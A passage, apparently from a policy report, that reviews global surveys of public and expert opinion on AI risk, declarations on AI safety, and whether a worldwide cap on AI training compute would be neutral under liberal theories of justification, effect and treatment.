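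The sample affects Brazil's results in the opposite direction. Brazil is among the most worried countries in Pew's face-to-face survey, but in the Ipsos survey more Brazilians were excited than nervous. Ipsos works mostly online, and its samples in countries such as Brazil tend to be more urban and better educated than the population. Poushter and colleagues found that, in about half of the countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned. Age also accounts for some of the gap between Pew's Italian figure and GlobeScan's, since 58% of people in Italy aged 50 or over were mainly concerned, compared with 34% of those under 35.

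Some survey results hold even when the wording of the question changes. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In a recent Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The other 37% chose the middle answer, and many of them would have chosen one side or the other if the survey had not offered it.

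### Richer and poorer countries

People in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI. In a newer Pew survey of 37 countries, concern was especially widespread in high-income ones (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, half of people in emerging economies think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies. In the Public First poll, Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, while Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

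Gallup found a similar pattern in a survey with Microsoft, which sells AI products. Positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Gallup refers to a "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in several rich countries use AI a great deal and still worry about it. One of Gallup's scientists told Gault that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon".

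Concern about AI extends beyond the West, as Egypt and Palestine show. In an Ipsos survey, Indians were about as likely as Americans to say AI made them nervous. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), a 29-country study, found the most concern in the Philippines on all three of its questions, which covered lost jobs, driverless cars and surgery by robots. People in Japan and South Korea, both rich countries, were consistently more comfortable with the cars and the surgery. Views also differ within the West. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that, among the Westerners surveyed, Britons and Australians were the most likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

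Attitudes also differ much less between countries than within them. Bautista and colleagues calculate that a person's country accounts for only 5–7% of the variation in attitudes, about the same share that cultural group explained in the experiment on control over AI. A Nigerian's views may be closer to a Canadian's than to a neighbour's. Generalising about what "the Global South" thinks of AI risk is therefore misleading, whether the aim is to dismiss the concern as Western or to claim that everyone shares it.

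People can be hopeful about AI and still think it is dangerous. Ipsos found that excitement was highest in countries where people expected AI to improve the economy. Someone in Lagos may see the same risks as someone in Toronto but have more to gain. Trust in regulators may also explain some of the difference in excitement. In the survey by Poushter and colleagues, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans.

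Poushter and colleagues also found that 79% of Nigerians trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 79% trusted China. Nigeria was not typical. The medians across all 25 countries were 37% for the United States and 27% for China, and only 24% of Mexicans trusted the United States. Critics who fear that AI rules will entrench the two leading powers may be right about the effects, but they cannot assume that people in poorer countries share their distrust.

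### Loss of control, extinction and priority

Public First came closer to asking about the dangers that existential-risk framing emphasises. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears in its poll, along with lost jobs and misuse, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". This is fairly good evidence that the fear has spread well beyond Silicon Valley. But Zhang and Johnson give no figure for this fear, and "takes control" could mean a machine overthrowing governments or software deciding who gets a loan.

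Evidence about extinction is narrower. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of this. The poll appeared within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, so some of the concern may have been a reaction to the news. It also covered only the United States, where people are unusually negative about AI in general.

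Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that a question people in one country find easy may confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much. In Pew's survey, 47% of Americans but only 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI. If a pollster asked Kenyans who had never heard of AI how likely it was to cause human extinction, their answers would reveal very little.

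Surveys provide even less evidence of which problems people put first. GlobeScan let people call every problem on its list very serious, so its results do not show how young Indians rank AI against poverty or pollution. Public First asked people to choose their top concerns, and AI came ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between states. However, the option "AI development" covers lost jobs as well as extinction, so a person who chose it might want retraining schemes rather than limits on superintelligence. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI, extinction was the weakest theme.

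Pollsters would learn more by asking people what they would give up to reduce the risk of extinction. For example, they could ask whether people would accept a ten-year delay in new AI medicines if it cut the risk from 2% to 1%, and then vary the delay and the risk. Until someone does this in many countries, neither supporters nor critics of the survival-first standard can claim that most people worldwide agree with them.

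People do seem to share a wish for rules. Melbourne Business School describes AI's risks as "areas of universal concern" and reports that the public expects both national and international regulation. But the concerns it lists include AI-driven manipulation of elections, which worries 64% of people. Support for regulation could therefore come largely from people who want protection against present harms.

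### Two surveys of AI researchers

The results of expert surveys can differ just as sharply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Just over half of those who answered one question gave a probability of at least 10% that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...".

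A team at University College London asked researchers a different question: "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 of the free-text answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% named existential risk, and concludes that most researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios.

Both results can be true. A group of 100 researchers could all believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction at some point and is certain to help criminals next year. If they all worried most about the criminals, 100% would count as seeing a substantial risk of extinction under Grace and colleagues' method, but none would name it under the London method. People can also think a disaster fairly likely but rarely worry about it, perhaps because it seems distant or they feel unable to prevent it.

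The figure is also low because respondents could give many different answers. Only 10.6% of respondents in the London survey named malicious use, the most common worry, while 4.5% named bias and 3.8% named inequality. The 3.4% figure for existential risk therefore doesn't prove that researchers were unconcerned about it, since similar reasoning would imply that they were unconcerned about bias.

The choice of categories also affects the result. "Alignment and control" (4.0% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories from existential risk. Together, the three come to at most 8.4%, which is closer to the figure for malicious use. The true share could be lower, because some respondents named more than one worry and some answers about alignment may have concerned ordinary errors.

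Grace and colleagues' figures also depend on wording. They gave different researchers different versions of the question. The median answer was 10% when the question mentioned loss of control, and 5% when it asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind. The broader question should have received an answer at least as high, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. It would be unwise to treat any of these percentages as a measurement of the risk itself.

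Many researchers therefore consider an existential catastrophe a serious possibility, but few name it when asked for their greatest worry. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

### What governments and public figures have signed

Declarations and open letters show what people with different interests will endorse in public. Four of them differ considerably in the weight they give to catastrophe and development.

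| Text | Who agreed to it | Catastrophe | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" and problems of control, but not extinction | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | More than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations | Engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and weakening human control | A brief mention of AI's potential to improve well-being |
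| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, religious figures and celebrities, later joined by many thousands of others | Loss of control and possible extinction | A brief mention of health and prosperity |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international organisations | No mention of extinction | The main subject |

The two government texts differ mostly in emphasis. At Bletchley, governments focused on the most capable models but also agreed that AI could support sustainable growth and narrow the development gap. In New Delhi, they called for wider access to AI, training for workers and the use of AI in science and public services. They treated safety mainly as a matter of making systems secure and trustworthy, and relied on voluntary measures.

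A missing word is weak evidence of what a government believes, so the change does not show that poorer countries are unconcerned about catastrophe. China, India, the United States and Britain endorsed both texts, and they had not all changed their minds about AI in between. The hosts had different aims, and diplomats also look for wording that nobody will refuse to sign. A year before New Delhi, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit. Even the words that do appear are weak evidence of what a government would pay for, since neither declaration commits anyone to a costly measure.

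Neither text ranks catastrophe above other concerns, so neither supports the survival-first standard.

The open letters go further because their signatories do not have to carry out what they propose. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting. The Call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do and on ways to enforce those limits. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and former Irish president Mary Robinson. Governments look almost certain to miss the deadline, partly because Donald Trump rejected global regulation in November.

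The Call lists human rights violations and mass unemployment alongside engineered pandemics. Someone worried mainly about present harms could sign it, and so could someone who fears extinction, though the Call does not use that word. It is therefore better evidence that these people could form a coalition than that they agree on the greatest danger.

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, is more specific. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. People with opposing politics signed it, including Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, as did prominent Chinese computer scientists.

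This call for a ban comes closer to prioritizing survival than anything governments have signed, but it applies only to superintelligence. A signatory could support the ban and still think that access and fairness matter more for every other kind of AI. The signatories are also self-selected, so even a very long list of them is not evidence of what most people want. Judging whether the ban's second condition, public support, has been met would require much better surveys than those that exist, including in countries where many people have barely heard of AI.

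## Whether a shared reason makes a policy neutral

Even if better surveys one day showed that nearly everyone wants governments to prevent an AI catastrophe, a policy based on that shared reason could still burden some people much more than others. Whether such a policy is neutral depends on what neutrality requires. Political philosophers have argued about what it requires for decades, mostly in relation to religion and ways of life.

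Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes neutrality in the reasons for a policy, in its results, and in how the policy itself treats people.

### Neutral reasons

Neutrality of justification concerns only the reasons for a policy. The American philosopher John Rawls wanted governments to rely on ideas that citizens of different faiths could share, such as freedom, equality and fairness. Under this view, a government could ban Sunday work to give workers a day of rest, but not because God forbids it.

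The standard objection is that too many policies would count as neutral. Suppose a government makes one religion official in order to keep the peace. Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, reports Patten's view that this policy counts as neutral because avoiding bloodshed is a neutral aim. Yet the state has plainly favoured one religion. The argument for putting survival first also starts from something nearly everyone wants and leaves open what the government may do to get it.

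Governments can also give neutral reasons insincerely. *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality Objection* describes how the city of Hialeah in Florida banned animal sacrifice, a central practice of the Afro-Caribbean religion Santeria. The city argued that the carcasses endangered public health, but it let hunters take home animals that were just as unsanitary. The US Supreme Court ruled against the city in 1993. Under the general test that the paper draws from this case, a state that forbids one action because it is dangerous must also forbid similar actions that are equally dangerous.

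### Neutral results

Under neutrality of effect, a state that makes some ways of life more successful than others must offset the difference. Patten, adapting an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, measures success by how many people follow a way of life and how easy it is to follow.

Hardly any policy passes this test. Even protecting basic liberties fails, because boring and unpopular ways of life lose followers when people are free to leave them. Patten takes this argument partly from the philosopher Will Kymlicka. A fair distribution of wealth also fails, because it makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Few liberals think the state owes anything to these people or to those whose way of life loses followers.

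Rawls gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, quotes him as saying that state action is bound to influence which beliefs "endure and gain adherents over time". Rawls thought it futile to try to counteract this influence, or even to find out how deep it goes. A change in school hours might affect how many children learn their parents' religion, but nobody could separate its effect from that of everything else that happened over the next fifty years.

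Raz goes further and argues that a state cannot even come close to being neutral. According to Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), Raz thinks that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral. If a government stands by while a large group crowds out a small one, it is hard to say whether it has stayed neutral or taken the large group's side.

It is also unclear what baseline to compare a policy's effects with. Tahzib points out that if the baseline is the current number of followers of each religion, the test protects whatever past favouritism produced. If the baseline is equal numbers, a state with many Christians and few Hindus would have to make their numbers equal. Lister adds that, compared with having no such laws, laws against assault help the weak more than the strong, but this does not make the laws biased.

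Tahzib still thinks it is a mistake to ignore effects completely. If we did, we could not criticize a state as non-neutral even if its laws, each adopted for a neutral reason, gradually brought all of public life into line with one worldview.

### Neutral treatment

Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival views of the good life equally. He imagines a local authority that opens a field to any team sport. Plenty of residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game, so the cricketers gain almost nothing. The authority has still treated both groups alike, because it gave them the same right to use the field. Basic liberties pass this test, and an official religion fails it even if it keeps the peace.

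One objection comes from the philosopher Chiara Cordelli, whose example appears in *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality Objection*. She imagines a state that gives equal help to every religion and to atheists, but only because it believes the one true God demands this. This state passes Patten's test even though its official reason favours one faith.

Lister raises a different problem, which is that treating people the same may not be treating them as equals. If a philanthropist gives equal sums for after-school activities to a rich school and a poor one, the poor school may still be unable to offer any. We need a theory of justice to decide which differences between people a policy should take into account.

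Lister also observes that if too many policies pass the test of justification, the test is not sufficient, but it may still be necessary. Some philosophers defend the view that it is necessary but not sufficient. They point out that a neutral reason usually leaves several ways to carry out a policy. Suppose a city has to close a bridge for repairs one day a week, and any day would do. It chooses Friday without asking anyone, and a religious minority can no longer cross the river to worship. The city has a neutral reason for closing the bridge but no good reason for choosing Friday. The burden is harder to excuse if the city could easily have avoided it, if the same minority usually loses out, and if nobody gave them a chance to object.

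### Is neutrality itself neutral?

Patten bases neutrality on what he calls "fair opportunity for self-determination", meaning a fair chance for everyone to live by the values they actually hold. He accepts that this is a particular liberal value and that some people reject it. He also thinks a state owes no neutrality to views hostile to other people's self-determination. On this view, someone who wanted AI to replace humanity against its will could not fairly complain that a safety law was biased against that ideal.

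Critics have long argued that a neutral state favours individualistic ways of life. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, replied that they had misinterpreted liberal theory but had raised important questions about the relationship between state, society and culture. The dispute matters here because some of the Indigenous writers discussed earlier start from obligations among relatives, including animals and land. They might reasonably ask why a fair chance for each individual should be the standard, and a policy could pass all three tests and still not look neutral to them.

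### A worldwide cap on AI training

None of these works is about AI, so the following example, its figures and its verdicts are this report's own. Suppose every government agrees to ban any training run that uses more computing power than the largest one completed so far. Inspectors visit data centres to enforce the cap. Companies may keep using their existing models and train new ones within the cap. The official reason is to reduce the chance that AI will kill everyone or permanently escape human control.

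Philosophers designed these tests for rival views of the good life, but a company is not a view of the good life, and a sick person may have the same values as a healthy neighbour. Applied strictly, the tests would miss many of the complaints about existential-risk framing. This section therefore uses them more broadly, to compare how the cap affects people's prospects, whatever their beliefs.

Suppose a leading company was planning a training run ten times the size of the cap, and its nearest rival was planning one half the cap's size. Without the cap, the leader's next model would have used 20 times as much computing as the rival's. With it, the leader can use at most twice as much. The leader also loses part of what it spent on data centres for the larger run. But it keeps its customers, and no competitor can overtake it by training something bigger. The cap could therefore shrink the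 company's lead while making its position more secure.

A cap on training runs doesn't disrupt the current plans of a country without frontier models if its largest planned run is a hundredth the size of the cap. Its developers also have time to catch up while the leaders are held at the limit. But the country gives up the better models it might have bought from abroad, and its own companies can never pass the leaders by training on a larger scale.

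The cap gives everyone the same protection from extinction, but it does little for a community that existing systems already harm. Suppose landlords in a city use software that wrongly rejects tenants from one minority. Its developer trained it with far less computing power than the cap allows, so the landlords can keep using it. AI companies that cannot build larger models may try to sell their existing ones more widely, which could make the problem worse.

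A sick person waiting for a new treatment might lose the most. Suppose that, without the cap, there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone in the next few years and, if it does not, a 30% chance that a treatment arrives in time. The cap cuts the risk of catastrophe to 1%, but it also slows research, which cuts the chance of a treatment to 20%.

| | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Sick person's chance of survival | 98% × 30% = 29.4% | 99% × 20% = 19.8% |
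| Healthy neighbour's chance of survival | 98% | 99% |

The neighbour gains one percentage point and the sick person loses nearly ten. The effect on treatments might be much smaller, because clinical trials take years however good the AI is. But with these figures, the cap reduces the sick person's chance of survival if it lowers the chance of a treatment by more than about 0.3 percentage points. The sick person may still support the cap, perhaps for the sake of their children.

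The next table gives the result of each test for each of the four.

| | Justification | Effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | Passes | Fails: it loses its next model and much of its lead | Passes: everyone faces the same limit |
| Country without frontier models | Passes | Fails: it gains on the leaders but loses better imported models | Passes, if no powerful country is exempt |
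| Community harmed by existing systems | Passes | Fails: the harm continues | Disputed: it depends on what else governments do about AI |
| Sick person | Passes | Fails: the cap costs them more than it costs healthy people | Passes formally, though the burden may be unfair |

### Why the results differ

The cap passes the test of justification in every row because a policy's official reason is the same for everyone. It would fail if governments defended it by appealing to trillions of future digital minds, since that reason depends on a disputed view of what makes the future good.

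Tahzib quotes Rawls as saying that public justifications may use the conclusions of science when these are "not controversial", but the probability of an AI catastrophe is extremely controversial. On a strict reading, governments would have to wait until experts agreed. That seems too strict, because experts might agree only after a disaster. Governments could instead appeal to the much less controversial claim that many experts take the danger seriously. Rawls also applied his demand for public justification mainly to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and a limit on computing may be neither.

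Exemptions would be a more serious problem. If armies could exceed the cap, the cap would have the same defect as Hialeah's rules, because a military model could escape human control as easily as a civilian one. People in countries without such armies would have good reason to suspect that the cap was really meant to preserve someone's advantage.

The cap fails the test of effect in every row, but some of these failures matter more than others. The company's loss resembles a violent person's loss under a law against assault. If its training run would endanger everyone, the company has no right to carry it out and little reason to complain when governments stop it. The sick person's loss matters more because that person has not endangered anybody.

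The best comparison for neutrality of treatment is a fire service, one of Patten's examples. A city that sends fire engines to a synagogue helps the synagogue, but it remains neutral because it would do the same for any other building and everyone values the service. Protection against extinction is similar. The tenants might answer that governments that inspect every large data centre but ignore the software landlords use are responding to only one kind of alarm. This complaint would be much weaker if other officials were dealing effectively with housing discrimination. Whether the cap treats the tenants equally therefore depends on other policies as well as on its text.

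Patten also imagines a town that pays for essential services, such as schools, with a special tax on lacrosse. Everyone benefits from the schools, but lacrosse players pay an extra share. The sick person could say that the cap does something similar, since it makes everyone safer but places an extra burden on patients. The cases differ because large training runs are the source of the danger, whereas lacrosse has nothing to do with schools. This is a good reason to restrict the runs, but it does not explain why patients should bear the burden without help.

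### What unequal burdens prove

Suppose a town demolishes ten houses to build a flood barrier. The owners want protection from floods as much as their neighbours do. They could agree that the town needs a barrier and still object that the council paid them nothing, or that another route would have spared their homes.

Likewise, the cap's unequal effects do not show that the reason for it was biased or insincere. A critic would need other evidence for that, such as an exemption for powerful countries. But the burdens of preventing extinction can be unfair even though everyone has a reason to prevent it, so a supporter cannot answer complaints about those burdens just by repeating that extinction would be bad for everyone.

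A policy that is not neutral may still be justified. Patten treats neutrality as a weighty consideration that others can sometimes outweigh. It matters whether the state has an important aim that it can achieve only by departing from neutrality. Preventing extinction is clearly important enough, but supporters of the cap would find it harder to show that each of its burdens is necessary.

*Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality Objection* gives the example of a youth soccer association that bans head coverings because they cause injuries. The ban has a neutral reason and applies to everyone, but it burdens Muslim girls more than other players. If someone designed a safe sports hijab, the association would no longer have a good reason to forbid it.

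A medical exemption from the cap might work in the same way. Suppose a developer wanted to train an unusually large model on only protein data, and could show that it would never develop the general abilities that make loss of control possible. Stopping this run would harm patients without making anyone safer from a runaway AI. The model might still help someone design a biological weapon, so it would need separate tests. But governments could not justify refusing to consider an exemption merely by pointing out that everyone wants to survive.

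### Making the burdens fairer

Compensation is the most obvious remedy. Lister discusses official languages. A state has to run its courts and parliament in a few languages, and speakers of the others lose out through no fault of their own. Because justice does not require any particular choice of language, these speakers may deserve some accommodation elsewhere. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that neutrality of effect would oblige the state to compensate unpopular religious sects for failing to attract members. This is a good objection to compensating people for every disadvantage, but it is much weaker when a policy burdens some people in order to protect everyone.

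The leading company has a poor claim to compensation if its plans were dangerous. Patients have a better claim, although money cannot replace lost years of life. Governments could help them more by paying for medical research that stays below the cap. The chips the leading company had set aside for its banned run could do ten runs at the maximum permitted size, and governments could reserve some of that capacity for medicine.

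Shared access would do more for the country without frontier models. The agreement could require leading companies to offer their permitted models to every country on the same terms. Nuclear powers also promised to share the benefits of their technology, so a government wary of such promises would want access to begin on the same day as the limits. But sharing could make things worse for the tenants, because their problem is that landlords already use AI.

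If affected groups helped design a policy, they could point out burdens that governments had not noticed or did not need to impose. Representatives of the tenants might ask inspectors who already visit AI companies to test models for discrimination during the same visits, which would add little cost. Poorer countries could object to military exemptions, and patients' groups could propose rules for medical ones. These groups' advice could be useful even if none of them had a veto.

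An expiry date, such as a rule that the cap lapses after three years unless governments renew it, would help keep a temporary sacrifice from becoming permanent. This would matter to patients, and to countries that don't want today's limits to fix their position permanently. But a limit on computing becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, after three years a training run at the limit could achieve what now takes eight times as much computing. An honest review might therefore conclude that the cap should be lower. Automatic expiry could also end the protection if an unrelated dispute kept governments from renewing the cap.

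### The cost of bargaining

The obvious objection to all these remedies is that they take time to negotiate, and the danger continues in the meantime. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in any given year and the cap would halve it. With eight billion people alive, each year of delay would mean 40 million more deaths in expectation. Unfair compensation terms would be very unlikely to do that much harm.

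But the answer depends heavily on the risk. If the annual chance of extinction were one in 100,000, the same calculation would give 40,000 lives. A careless cap that delayed important medicines could lead to more deaths than that. Powerful people have also used urgency to excuse harm to people with little power, so those who would bear the burdens have reason to ask how good the estimate is.

Governments could reduce the conflict by imposing a temporary cap at once and negotiating the rest while it was in force. But those who benefit from the cap would have little reason to pay for it once they were protected. To address this, the first agreement could include a default. For instance, if negotiators had not settled the terms within a year, a levy on the largest AI companies could automatically take effect and fund medical research and access for poorer countries. Companies that wanted different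 terms would then have a reason to negotiate quickly.

Bargaining also tends to favour the powerful. A government that hosts a leading company could wreck the cap by refusing to join, so others would have to offer it something. A country without large data centres could make no such threat, and patients and tenants would probably not take part in the negotiations. The company could receive the most generous compensation even though its claim is the weakest. Negotiators would be more likely to avoid this result if they first agreed how to measure the burdens and then tied the payments to those measurements.
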